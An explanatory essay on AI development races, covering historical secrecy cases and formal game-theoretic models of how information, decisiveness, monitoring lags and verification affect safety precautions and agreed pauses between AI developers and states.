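A government can also use secrecy to seem stronger than it is. In the late 1950s the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". Emery-Xu and colleagues explain that Soviet leaders hoped the United States would think itself too far behind to compete and would give in to their demands. The US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union would have hundreds of intercontinental missiles as early as 1959. Americans called the supposed Soviet lead the "missile gap".

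American spy planes had photographed only part of the Soviet Union, so analysts could not rule out missiles elsewhere. Spy satellites began returning photographs in August 1960 and covered far more of the country. By 1961 American officials knew that the United States was ahead. It had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4.

Khrushchev's bluff backfired, because the United States responded by building missiles faster. By 1965 it had more than 1,000. Emery-Xu and colleagues attribute the build-up to the false belief that America was behind, but the United States added most of these missiles after satellites had corrected it. The Air Force also had an interest in high estimates of Soviet strength, since it would operate most of the new American missiles. As with the Manhattan Project, better information came too late to stop a programme that already had support.

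Honest demonstrations can speed up a race too. When the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957, the United States gave its delayed satellite programme a higher priority and launched a satellite four months later. In formal models of races, the effect of such news depends partly on how close the competitors are.

### How well do these cases apply to AI?

A stolen AI model would probably erase a lead much faster than the stolen bomb design did. The Soviet Union had a description of the American bomb in 1945 and still needed four years to build one. A thief with a model's weights could run the model at once. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) notes that copying the weights is trivial for someone with unrestricted access.

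AI companies also have less control over their staff than Los Alamos did. Los Alamos staff lived on site under close surveillance, and the authorities monitored their contact with the outside world. Dean Ball told AI Frontiers that top engineers would join a startup if the government tried to send them to rural North Dakota. Sella Nevo, a RAND researcher, replied that only the small groups who work directly with the weights of the most advanced models need to follow the strictest rules.

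Another difference is that competitors can buy an AI model and test it on the day it goes on sale, which was impossible with atomic bombs. A mistake as large as the missile gap would therefore be hard to sustain for years about released models, though it could still happen with internal ones. In one respect the bomb was harder to keep secret, because testing it scattered radioactive debris. American aircraft detected debris from the first Soviet test within days. Successfully training an AI model leaves nothing as distinctive for other countries to find.

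The historical record also lacks many of the most useful cases. Historians can study programmes that someone exposed or a government admitted to, but not those that remain secret, and they may hear little about projects that failed early. This probably makes secrecy look less effective than it is. South Africa, for example, built six nuclear weapons between 1979 and 1990 and then dismantled them. The United States had been suspicious enough to stop exporting nuclear fuel to South Africa, but the public got confirmation only in 1993, when President F. W. de Klerk chose to announce that the weapons had existed. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that hiding the weapons prevented a race, although South Africa's neighbours might have been unable to compete anyway.

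## Does knowing how far rivals have got make a race safer?

In 1942, American scientists hurried to build an atomic bomb because they thought Germany was ahead. Better information might have let them slow down, which suggests that a race is safer when competitors can see each other's progress. But in an early mathematical model of an AI race, *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), disaster is least likely when no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. The paper calls this an *information hazard*, Bostrom's term for a risk that comes from spreading true information. Ten years later, Emery-Xu and colleagues changed one assumption and found that openness is often safer than secrecy.

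### A race in which the highest score always wins

In the 2013 model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability *c* between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely. Each team then chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

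A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, 1 − *e* if another team wins safely, and 0 if there is a disaster, where *e* is the *enmity* between teams. When *e* is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and when *e* is 1, a rival's safe win is as bad for the team as a disaster.

The number μ measures how much capability matters compared with dropping precautions. A team can gain at most one point by dropping all its precautions. If μ is 20, teams usually differ in capability by several points, so dropping precautions rarely changes the winner. If μ is 0.5, the weakest possible team can overtake the strongest by giving up slightly more than half a point of safety.

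Armstrong and colleagues work out the Nash equilibrium for three cases. In the first, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. They had in mind researchers who know their resources but not how hard AI is to build or which approach will work. All teams then choose the same level of safety, and each of the *n* teams wins with probability 1/*n*.

If one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth *s* to it and a rival's win is worth (1 − *e*)*s*, so the difference is *es* and the expected gain is ε*es*/μ. But the team had a 1/*n* chance of winning anyway, and in that case its AI would now be less safe, so its expected loss is ε/*n*. The gain and the loss are equal when *s* is μ/(*en*), which is the equilibrium level of safety. If μ/(*en*) is more than 1, every team chooses complete safety.

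In the second case, each team knows its own capability, *x*, but not its rivals'. A strong team will probably win anyway, so it has less to gain by taking risks than a weak team does. The same comparison of gain and cost gives a safety level of *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), again capped at 1. People seem to behave similarly. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who had fallen behind chose unsafe development more often.

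In the third case, everyone knows everyone's capability, and the best team leads the second team by Δ. If the best team chooses safety *s*, the second team can overtake it by choosing safety just below *s* − Δ, for a payoff of about *s* − Δ. If the second team lets the best team win, it gets (1 − *e*)*s*. The best team chooses the highest safety at which overtaking isn't worthwhile, so *s* − Δ = (1 − *e*)*s*, which gives *s* = Δ/*e*.

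The probability of disaster is an average over all the capabilities that chance might produce. In the table, *k* = *en* − *e* + 1.

| What teams know | Winner's safety (at most 1) | Probability of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | μ/(*en*) | 1 − μ/(*en*), or 0 if μ is at least *en* |
| Their own capability | *x*/*k* | 1 − *n*μ/((*n* + 1)*k*) if μ is below *k*; otherwise *k*ⁿ/((*n* + 1)μⁿ) |
| Everyone's capability | Δ/*e* | 1 − μ/(*e*(*n* + 1)) if μ is below *e*; otherwise the same plus (μ − *e*)ⁿ⁺¹/(*e*(*n* + 1)μⁿ) |

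### Two worked examples

Suppose two teams hate to lose (*e* = 1) and are in a race where capability matters a good deal (μ = 2). If neither knows any team's capability, including its own, both choose complete safety, because *en* is 2, the same as μ, and there is no risk. If each knows only its own capability, *x*, its safety is *x*/2. The winner's capability averages 4/3, so its safety averages 2/3 and the risk is 1/3, or 33.3 per cent. If both know both capabilities, the last formula in the table gives a risk of 1 − 2/3 + 1/12, or 41.7 per cent.

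Suppose two teams have less enmity (*e* = 0.5) and cutting corners matters more in their race (μ = 0.5). Teams that know nothing choose a safety of 0.5. With private information, a team with capability *x* chooses a safety of *x*/1.5. The winner's capability averages one third, so its safety averages about 0.22. With public information, the winner's safety is its lead divided by *e*. The lead averages one sixth, so the winner's safety averages about 0.33.

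| | Nothing known | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|
| *e* = 1, μ = 2 | 0% | 33.3% | 41.7% |
| *e* = 0.5, μ = 0.5 | 50% | 77.8% | 66.7% |

Ignorance is safest in both races, but a government or company can't choose it, because a team that has tested its own models can't forget the results. The practical choice is between private and public information, and which is safer differs between the two examples. Armstrong and colleagues wrote that public information can be safer than private when both μ and enmity are low. More exactly, their formulas imply that public information is safer whenever μ is smaller than *e*, for any number of teams and any enmity below 1. So even the original model doesn't support a general rule that competitors should hide their progress from each other.

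### Why near ties are dangerous

In the earlier race, with μ = 2 and an enmity of 1, the two teams might have capabilities of 1.5 and 1.4. If each team knows only its own capability, the stronger team chooses a safety of 0.75 and wins, with a 25 per cent chance of disaster. If both capabilities are public, the stronger team knows that its lead is only 0.1. Its rival will overtake it unless it cuts its safety to 0.1, so the chance of disaster is 90 per cent.

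If the weaker team's capability is 0.3 instead, the risk under private information is still 25 per cent, because the stronger team doesn't know how far ahead it is. Under public information, the stronger team knows it leads by 1.2. The weaker team couldn't catch up even by dropping every precaution, so the stronger team chooses complete safety and the risk is zero.

Disclosure therefore makes close races more dangerous and uneven races safer. In this example, three quarters of randomly chosen pairs are within one point of each other, which is too close for the leader to choose complete safety. On average, disclosure does more harm than good.

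Openness does relatively more harm when capability matters more. With private information, a disaster is likely only if the winner is weak, and a weak team wins only if all its rivals are weak too. For two teams, the chance of that is inversely proportional to the square of μ. With public information, a close race is enough for a disaster, and the chance of a close race falls roughly in inverse proportion to μ. If μ rises from 2 to 20 at an enmity of 1, the risk drops from 33.3 to 0.3 per cent with private information and from 41.7 to 4.9 per cent with public information. Both races become much safer, but at the higher μ openness multiplies the risk by about 15.

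A wide gap between rivals can be more dangerous than a close race. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) study states that can deploy a technology before they have learned to make it safe. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the state that is behind is not very capable, that state uses the risky technology only if it catches up. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, earlier work by Stafford and others found that a larger gap lowers the risk when enmity is low but raises it when enmity is high. A state that is far behind a hated rival may deploy something dangerous because it expects to lose otherwise. In the 2013 model this can't happen with public information, because a team that is far enough behind has no chance of winning.

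### Enmity and the number of teams

Reducing enmity makes the race safer in all three cases. With two teams and μ = 2, halving enmity from 1 to 0.5 cuts the risk from 33.3 to 18.8 per cent under private information and from 41.7 to 22.9 per cent under public information. Switching from public to private information reduces the risk much less at either level of enmity.

Emery-Xu and colleagues distinguish two sources of enmity. One is existing rivalry, like that between the United States and Germany during the Second World War. The United States would presumably have taken fewer risks if it had been racing Britain. The other is a technology so powerful that losing is very harmful whoever wins. Even bitter enemies have little reason to skip safety tests when developing slightly better fighter jets, because the loser is only a little worse off. Diplomacy can reduce the enmity that comes from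 rivalry. The enmity that comes from the technology is harder to change, although an agreement to share the benefits would help.

Adding teams increases the danger when information is public or when nobody knows anything. With private information, adding teams can raise or lower the danger. At an enmity of 0.5 and μ = 1, going from two teams to five raises the risk from 56 to 72 per cent. At μ = 5, it lowers the risk from 3 to 1.3 per cent, because a weak team that cut corners is less likely to win against more rivals.

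Armstrong and colleagues suggest merging teams, building trust, sharing technology and steering research towards approaches where risk-taking brings little advantage. They also suggest that teams keep what they know about their own capabilities secret when enmity is high or capability matters a lot. But they admit in a footnote that secrecy could make it harder to build trust and reach agreements. Since lower enmity reduces risk so much, secrecy that prevented reconciliation could easily do more harm than good.

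### What changes when the weaker team can win?

In the 2013 model, a team with even the slightest advantage in score wins for certain. Emery, Park and Trager (2022), in *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, an early version of the 2023 article, call this assumption extreme. Real research involves luck. In a summary of their work, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager give the example of graphite, which Fermi used to slow neutrons. Soviet scientists had already discovered that it would work but failed to use it in their nuclear programme.

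The later model has two competitors, usually described as states, and keeps the same capabilities, safety levels and enmity. But the score now gives only a probability of winning. If one state's score is higher than the other's by *d*, it wins with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−*md*)).

Economists call this a logistic contest, and *m* is the *decisiveness* of the race. At *m* = 0, each state wins half the time whatever it does. A lead of 0.1 gives a 60 per cent chance of winning at *m* = 4, 67 per cent at *m* = 7 and over 99 per cent at *m* = 50. As *m* grows without limit, the contest approaches the 2013 model.

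Suppose both states have the same capability and know it. In the 2013 model, neither can settle on a safety level above zero, because the other could win outright by choosing a slightly lower one. In a logistic contest, cutting safety by ε raises a state's chance of winning by only *m*ε/4. This adds *mεes*/4 to its expected payoff, while the extra danger lowers that payoff by ε/2. The gain and loss are equal when *s* is 2/(*me*). At an enmity of 0.9, tied states choose a safety of 0.56 if *m* is 4 and 0.32 if *m* is 7. These races are still risky, but much less so than in the 2013 model, which predicts certain disaster for a tie.

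Disclosure still leads states to compete less if they learn they are far apart, but to cut corners if they learn they are close. As a race becomes less decisive, this corner-cutting falls quickly, because closely matched states now gain little from the small edge they were taking risks for. When each state knows only its own capability, a weak state can't tell whether its rival is far ahead, level or even weaker, so it keeps taking risks for longer.

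Falling decisiveness also makes a weak, careless state more likely to win by luck. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that greater caution usually outweighs this effect, and that risk falls to zero in all three cases as *m* approaches zero.

In their main example, μ is 1.44 and enmity is 0.9. Private information is riskier than public information when *m* is below about 6, and less risky above that. The 2022 version gives figures for two values of *m*. The table converts these to probabilities of disaster and uses the formulas to fill in the remaining cases.

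| Decisiveness | Nothing known | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|
| *m* = 4 | 0% | 36% | 31% |
| *m* = 7 | 7% | 45% | 47% |
| Unlimited (the 2013 model) | 20% | 49.5% | 49.5% |

The difference between private and public information is only a few percentage points in this example, and it almost disappears when decisiveness is unlimited. Decisiveness matters more than who knows what. Openness could do much more damage in other races, as it does in the 2013 model when μ is 20. High decisiveness therefore makes openness very dangerous only at some levels of μ and enmity.

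Emery-Xu and colleagues also relax a second assumption, that only the winner can cause a disaster. A state that loses may still run dangerous tests or deploy an unsafe system. If each state's safety level contributes half of the overall safety, and nobody knows any capabilities, the risk at *m* = 7 rises from 7 to 49 per cent. Each state's precautions lower its own score as much as before, but it gets only part of the benefit. This makes the race more dangerous whatever the states know about each other. Only the first change, letting the weaker side win, reversed the result about information.

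### Is the race to advanced AI decisive?

Nobody has measured *m* for AI, and it is hard to see how anyone could. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest looking at how certain people are about the path to the technology. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, so nobody could say how much a little extra effort would help. By 1942 the range had narrowed enough for the United States to forecast how long the work would take. It greatly increased spending and, in their account, became less careful. This fits the model, but by then the United States had also entered the war and grown more afraid of Germany, so greater certainty may not have been the main cause.

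Emery and colleagues contrast two possibilities for AI. If developers can reach powerful AI by training known kinds of model with more computing power, a small advantage in chips may decide who wins, especially if important abilities appear suddenly at a certain scale. If they need new ideas and don't know where to look for them, luck will matter more. Both seem partly true. Computing power is essential, but better methods keep reducing the amount needed, so a developer with fewer chips could still win by finding a good method first.

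Decisiveness probably rises as a race goes on and the remaining steps become clearer. That would favour openness about capabilities early and secrecy near the end. Bostrom considered a similar policy for publishing research. The policy is at least feasible for capabilities, because information about how good a rival's models are goes out of date within months, whereas a published method stays public. But competitors would have to agree on when the end was near, and each would have a reason to misjudge it in its own favour.

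Emery-Xu and colleagues also note in their summary that leading AI companies published results about their models' capabilities and still invested in safety research, which the 2013 model doesn't predict for close rivals. This could be because the race was moderately uncertain, because the companies had low enmity, or because they thought the decisive stage was years away. Their behaviour is therefore weak evidence about *m*, and they have since become more secretive.

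The 2023 article sorts historical races by how far apart the competitors were and by how much they knew.

| | Competitors close | Competitors far apart |
|---|---|---|
| Private information | South African nuclear weapons: low risk | Intercontinental missiles: high risk |
| Public information | Space race: high risk | Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty: low risk |

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty illustrates how openness can discourage a race. Countries such as Argentina and Brazil had the technical ability to build nuclear weapons, but they knew they were far behind the nuclear powers and would face strong retaliation, so they accepted peaceful nuclear technology instead. North Korea, which was much more hostile to its rivals, built nuclear weapons anyway.

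The other cases fit less well. The missile race is in the private row, but American fears grew partly out of Khrushchev's public boasts, and the United States was in fact ahead. The space race was costly but not dangerous to the world in the way the model requires. The researchers chose the four cases to illustrate their model, so the cases can't do much to confirm it. Emery-Xu and colleagues warn readers not to change their minds too much because of any single model, including their own.

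### Choosing what to reveal, lying and spying

In both models, what competitors know is fixed before they make any decisions. Real developers choose what to reveal, and a company that believes it is far ahead has more reason to show its results than one that is struggling. If strong companies usually disclosed their capabilities, rivals would treat silence as a sign of weakness. Some weaker companies might then disclose too, to avoid looking weaker than they are, and private information might not stay private for long.

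The models also do not include lying. In the public case, each competitor knows the truth about the others, but an announcement is only useful to a rival that believes it. An AI company could exaggerate its progress, as Khrushchev did with his missiles. If rivals thought the race was close instead of hopeless, they would cut corners to catch up.

A company can also be honest and still not be believed. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race* has two AI labs, each with a private system that can warn it of danger. Each lab decides whether to pay for a costly safety project and whether to show its evidence to the other. The other lab may suspect that the evidence exaggerates the risk. The labs can then fail to act even on a compelling warning, because each fears losing its position in the race.

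Neither model covers the situation espionage creates, in which one side knows both sides' capabilities and the other knows only its own, much like the Soviet Union and the United States in 1945. Stealing methods or model weights also raises the thief's capability, whereas disclosure in the models tells rivals how capable a team is without helping them catch up. The victim of a theft might keep taking the precautions of a comfortable leader after losing its lead, or it might discover the theft and realize that the race is now close.

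Even without spies, the private case is more favourable to secrecy than real life is. A team in the model doesn't know its rival's capability, but it does know the range of possibilities and how likely each one is. The Americans who feared a German bomb had no such reliable knowledge, and they overestimated their rival. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that this kind of mistake can lead a competitor to put too much into capability and too little into safety. Public information would correct the mistake, a benefit that the comparison between the private and public cases leaves out.

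The 2013 model also leaves out time. Each competitor chooses its level of safety once, so, as *Racing to Ruin* (2026) points out, questions about observing rivals and coordinating with them over time don't arise. In a longer race, a developer could offer to be careful for as long as its rivals were. But it would need some way of seeing what they were doing, and *Cooperating against Catastrophe* finds that such restraint is harder to sustain when progress stays hidden for a while.

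## Can competitors hold back when each may advance in secret?

In 2026 the heads of several AI companies said they would like to slow down if their rivals did too. At the World Economic Forum in January, Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause if he knew every competitor would join. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, agreed, but added that it was very hard to have "an enforceable agreement where they slow down and we slow down", as *Racing to Ruin* records.

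In a July statement, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies urged the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for *pacing*, which means holding capability growth to the speed at which safety work advances. Amodei also called for pacing on 12 September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He thinks an extra year or two before models become critically capable could greatly reduce the risk, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race*. He doesn't want companies to stop training models. His plan starts with independent evaluators inside each company. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common limits, and their governments would seek agreements with authoritarian governments.

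Hassabis, Sam Altman and Elon Musk supported him. But Musk added that research was unlikely to slow, and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public, as Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reported. Rivals would find it hard to tell a company that did this from one that had really slowed down.

Governments were less enthusiastic. President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins", and China dismissed the idea as a "Cold War playbook", according to Alberto's newsletter article *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. *Развитието на най-мощните модели с изкуствен интелект трябва да се забави*, in the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa, reports that Amodei himself thinks a general international pause is unlikely soon, because it would be hard to verify and a party might break it. He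 also wants to keep advanced chips from China so that it can't overtake the United States during a slowdown, according to The Indian Express's *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*.

These doubts stem from the fear of a *secret advance*, hidden capability work by a party that has agreed, or appears, to hold back. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) finds, using a static model, that two states can both prefer a joint pause and still race because neither trusts the other. A model has to include time to show how quickly a rival must discover cheating.

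### A race with a safety threshold

*Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh, studies when two firms would pace themselves without a government forcing them to. At every moment each firm chooses a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing), and its capability grows at that speed. A *safety threshold*, which represents the state of safety research and society's preparations, rises at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1.

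A disaster is possible only if the more capable firm is above the threshold. It could then happen at any time, and would end both firms' profits for good. The *hazard*, λ, is the rate at which a disaster occurs.

A firm with capability *A*, whose rival has capability *B*, earns profits at the rate exp(α*A* − β*B*). Its profits rise with its own progress and fall with its rival's. Because α is larger than β, both firms earn more if they advance together. They discount future profits at rate *r*.

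If both firms start on the threshold and pace forever, each gets 1/(*r* − *g*(α − β)) times its current rate of profit. If both race and the hazard above the threshold is constant, each gets 1/(*r* − (α − β) + λ) times that rate. Racing makes profits grow faster but exposes them to the hazard.

Fudenberg and Koh use α = 2, β = 1, *r* = 3 and *g* = 1/2 in one of their examples. With these values, pacing is worth 0.4 and racing is worth 1/(2 + λ), where λ is the hazard, so both firms prefer pacing if λ is above 0.5. Below 0.5, neither would keep to a permanent pacing agreement even if each could see everything the other did.

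A firm can't get the benefits of pacing if it is the only one to slow down. Fudenberg and Koh give an example in which the hazard rises with distance above the threshold and one firm has a small lead. If that firm slows down until its rival catches up, and the rival goes on racing, its payoff is 0.340, compared with 0.345 if it had raced from the start.

### How long can progress stay hidden?

Fudenberg and Koh then add a *monitoring lag*, the time it takes a firm to learn of a rival's advance. Each firm knows its own current capability but sees its rival's as it was *L* units of time ago. A model brings in profit and creates risk only after this lag, when the firm deploys it.

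To deter cheating, each firm can pace as long as everything it has seen of its rival is consistent with pacing, and race forever once something isn't. A firm that breaks this rule can race for a time *L* before its rival notices. The rival then races too, but both have the same top speed, so the cheating firm keeps its lead of (1 − *g*)*L* until disaster strikes.

With the values above and a constant hazard, their formula for the value of cheating becomes

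1/(1.5 + λ) − [1/(1.5 + λ) − 1/(2 + λ)] exp(−(1.5 + λ)*L*).

Pacing survives only if this is no more than 0.4, the value of pacing.

| Hazard | Value of cheating if the rival notices at once | Value of cheating if the rival never notices | Longest lag at which pacing survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.417 | 0.526 | None |
| 0.75 | 0.364 | 0.444 | 0.27 |
| 0.9 | 0.345 | 0.417 | 0.61 |
| 1 | 0.333 | 0.400 | Any |

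At a hazard of 0.75, a firm would do better by cheating than by pacing if its rival never found out, so pacing depends on the rival finding out soon enough. Cheating and pacing are equally good for the firm when the rival finds out after a lag of about 0.27. By then, the cheating firm's lead has made its profits 14 per cent higher than in an even race.

At a hazard of 0.9, the cheating firm has less time to enjoy its lead before a disaster ends its profits too. This makes cheating less tempting, so firms can keep pacing with a lag of up to about 0.61. At a hazard of 1, a firm gains nothing by cheating even if its rival never finds out. Monitoring therefore makes a difference only at hazards between 0.5 and 1, where the technology is dangerous enough for both firms to want restraint but not enough to deter cheating by itself.

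Faster safety research also helps, because pacing firms can then advance faster without danger, and a firm that races gains less of a lead over them. If *g* rises from 0.5 to 0.6 at a hazard of 0.75, the longest workable lag roughly triples, from 0.27 to 0.83.

These figures are illustrative, and a unit of time in the model has no fixed length. If racing together would multiply both firms' profits by about 2.7 in a year, a unit is a year and the two lags are about three and seven months. OpenAI's internal models have stayed ahead of its public ones by roughly one to five months, a similar range. But with a one-year unit, the firms would also value a profit a year away at only 5 per cent of the same profit today, and a hazard of 0.75 would mean a 53 per cent chance of disaster within a year. The example is better evidence about which changes help than about how many months a real company could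 safely stay silent.

In the model, Musk's idea of continuing research while withholding the results seems to have a drawback. Delaying deployment postpones the risk, at least if an internal AI model is harmless, but it also lengthens the monitoring lag, which makes cheating more attractive. Fudenberg and Koh instead suggest shortening the lag by letting embedded evaluators track unreleased AI models. But joint racing remains an equilibrium at every lag, so faster monitoring makes pacing possible without guaranteeing it.

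### Waiting for news that a rival has stopped

*Racing to Ruin*, an earlier paper by the same economists, is about a firm that may not know its rival has stopped. Each firm advances at full speed until it chooses to stop, and then it can't start again. The danger comes from developing the technology, so it ends when both firms have stopped. They continue to earn money from what they have already built.

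If each firm can see immediately when the other stops, neither goes beyond the point where further progress isn't worth the risk even to a firm whose rival is standing still. A firm that stops there knows that its rival will see this and stop too.

Now suppose that the news arrives after a random delay. A firm that stops first falls further behind until its rival hears about it, and the rival's work might cause a disaster in the meantime. Hearing nothing doesn't help either firm much, because the other may have stopped already. If news arrives at an average rate ω, the average delay is 1/ω. Racing until disaster becomes an equilibrium when ω is below

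*r*α/(λ − α + β).

In Fudenberg and Koh's main example, *r* = 0.1, λ = 1, α = 0.5 and β = 0.25, so this rate is 1/15, which means an average delay of 15 units of time. These firms can tolerate much longer delays than the firms in the pacing example, partly because they are far more patient.

If news arrives faster than this, both firms eventually stop in every equilibrium. But each wants the other to stop first, so that it can use the delay in news to get ahead. Both therefore go on somewhat longer than they should, by an expected amount that shrinks roughly in proportion to the delay.

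### Why faster news can make cooperation harder

A firm may also suspect that its rival will never stop, whatever the danger. Fudenberg and Koh call such a rival a "crazy type", as opposed to a rational one. In the same example, suppose each firm thinks there is only an 8 per cent chance that the other is rational. A firm that stops while its rival races forever gets a payoff of 0.74, compared with 1.18 if it had kept racing.

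The firms could agree to stop on a particular date. If both are rational and do so, each gets 10. But a firm might instead carry on until it hears that its rival has stopped. This adds some risk while it waits, but it avoids stopping when its rival never will. The faster the news arrives, the smaller the added risk and the more tempting it is to wait.

Without an agreed date, a firm could stop first and hope that its rival follows. Faster news makes this more attractive, because a rational rival will follow sooner. Either way, stopping is worthwhile only if the gain when the rival is rational, multiplied by the odds of 0.09, is at least 0.44.

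| Average delay | Stopping on an agreed date: gain × odds | Stopping first: gain × odds | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.53 | 0.09 | The firms can agree to stop, though they may also race |
| 1 | 0.28 | 0.32 | Both race until disaster |
| 0.5 | 0.17 | 0.46 | Stopping first becomes worthwhile |

The agreed stop fails once the news rate passes 0.43, and being the first to stop becomes worthwhile only when the rate reaches 1.79. Between these rates, every equilibrium ends in disaster, even though the firms could have cooperated if news had arrived more slowly. Each firm wants proof that the other has stopped, but neither gets it if both wait.

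The formulas imply that in this example, faster news destroys cooperation only if each firm thinks the chance that its rival is rational is between about 7 and 12 per cent. Firms with more trust lose nothing from faster news. These percentages are low because stopping together is worth more than eight times as much as racing, so even a small chance of it justifies the risk. Firms with less to gain from stopping together would need more trust.

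Fast news doesn't fully solve the problem either. With instant news and odds of 0.09, Fudenberg and Koh's result still allows up to a 30 per cent chance that two rational firms never stop.

### AI 2040: Plan A

The most detailed proposal for a pause between governments is *AI 2040 Plan A*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in July 2026. The group describes it as a recommendation, not a prediction. The group expects superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) to arrive in 2030 unless the American and Chinese governments act decisively. In the scenario, the two governments delay it until 2040.

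In the scenario, the two countries agree in 2029 to avoid a race. In 2035 they pause frontier development at the level of top human experts, and in 2040 they restart it. During the pause, each country declares its computing power, and inspectors count chips and audit data centres. Developers may train models only in audited data centres and must make their research transparent. Larsen, who co-wrote the scenario, told Axios' *First look* (2026) that development would take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year".

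Planned Obsolescence's *total research transparency would be nice* calls the plan an arms control deal, which would let both countries work on safety without worrying that the other was cutting corners. Semafor reports criticism from people who want faster AI progress and dismiss the idea that superintelligence will inevitably destroy humanity. They object to the reason for the pause, while another objection is that the pause wouldn't hold. According to a summary by the blogger hardlyworking1, *Executive summary*, the plan rejects a permanent pause partly because no pause can stop every covert project, and the risk that one succeeds grows with time.

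### Why the response window shrinks

In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models this risk with two countries, a leader and a follower six months behind. Gan calculates how the *response window* changes during a pause. This window is the time a country has to act after a rival begins a secret advance and before the advance becomes decisive.

At first, the follower gets about 81 per cent of its progress from *diffusion*, the spread of knowledge from the leader. Diffusion closes about 10.6 per cent of the remaining gap each month. If the leader halts, the follower has less and less to learn from it, so catching up takes 12 months instead of six.

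During an agreed pause, both countries stop improving their models but continue safety research and keep acquiring chips. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months. Because research has diminishing returns to computing power, research capacity doubles every year. A country that starts cheating late in the pause therefore has much more research capacity than one that cheats at the start, while the frontier it has to reach hasn't moved.

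If the follower starts advancing secretly when the pause begins, it takes 12 months to catch up. If it starts one year into the pause, it takes 8.6 months, and if it starts two years in, it takes 5.7 months. An inspection system that needs ten months to discover cheating would be fast enough at first but too slow a year later, even though the visible gap between the countries would be the same.

### The price of deterring a secret advance

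Gan then asks whether both countries would pay for enough monitoring. Each chooses to pause or advance, with the following payoffs (the leader's is first).

| | Follower pauses | Follower advances |
|---|---|---|
| Leader pauses | 2.5, 2.5 | 0.6, 3.2 |
| Leader advances | 3.2, 0.6 | 1, 1 |

Without monitoring, each country does better by advancing no matter what the other does. Both therefore advance and get a payoff of 1, though both would have preferred the joint pause. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

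Inspectors discover a secret advance at an average rate of *m* per month, for which each country pays 27*m*. If they discover it within the response window, the other country restarts its programme and both get 1. If they don't, the cheating country gets 3.2. If the probability of discovery in time is *q*, cheating is worth 3.2 − 2.2*q* on average. This equals the 2.5 from cooperating when *q* is about 32 per cent, so inspectors can deter cheating even if they would usually fail to discover it in time.

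When the window is 12 months, a 32 per cent chance of discovery requires an *m* of about 0.032, or one discovery every 31 months on average. Monitoring then costs each country 0.86 and leaves it with 1.64, which is better than racing. As the window shrinks, inspectors have to work faster to have the same chance of discovery, and monitoring costs more.

Each country gains 1.5 by cooperating instead of racing, so neither will pay more than that for monitoring. The cost reaches this limit 18.9 months into the pause, when the window has shrunk to 6.9 months. By month 24, monitoring would cost 1.8 and leave each country with only 0.7. Inspectors could still deter cheating, but both countries would rather race than pay for them.

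Gan varies the assumptions one at a time:

| Assumption | Last month in which the countries would cooperate |
|---|---|
| Main example | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| A country needs two months to restart its programme | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader, and no diffusion | Never |
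| Both countries do equal, verified safety research | 25.5 |

The game no longer applies by month 31.8 of the proposed 36-month pause, because the pause would then end before a cheating country could catch up. This does not mean that cooperation breaks down at that point.

Equal safety research makes the joint pause safer and therefore more valuable, so countries have less reason to cheat and are willing to pay more for monitoring. Cheaper monitoring matters most when the countries are evenly matched. A follower with as much computing power as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months. An agreement would therefore be impossible at Gan's main price for monitoring, even at the start, but possible at half that price.

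A country that cheated despite the monitoring would still succeed 68 per cent of the time. To cut this to 10 per cent at the start of the pause, inspectors would need to work six times as fast, at a cost to each country of about 5.2, more than three times what either gains from cooperating. Gan's cheapest agreement therefore works only against governments that weigh their odds of success. It would do much less to stop one determined to advance, like the "crazy" firms in *Racing to Ruin*.

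### How much do Gan's dates depend on the inputs?

The dates are less certain than a figure such as 18.9 months suggests, because they depend heavily on invented numbers. Gan says that no evidence guides the numbers for how much countries value survival and control, and describes the monitoring cost and the game's other national values as illustrative. The 12-month catch-up time and the follower's lag come from the AI Futures Project's judgements, and the growth rate of computing power is an assumption.

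The result depends heavily on the assumed risks. In the game, a race carries a 40 per cent chance of catastrophe. In Gan's simulation of the same scenario, the chance is 80 per cent for a race from the start of the pause and 2.3 per cent for a completed joint pause. At those risks, a leader that caught its rival cheating would rather keep waiting than race, so its threat to restart would not be credible. Safety research gradually makes a race less deadly, and after 6.1 months the threat becomes credible. Monitoring becomes too expensive at month 10.4, so the agreement could hold for only about four months in between.

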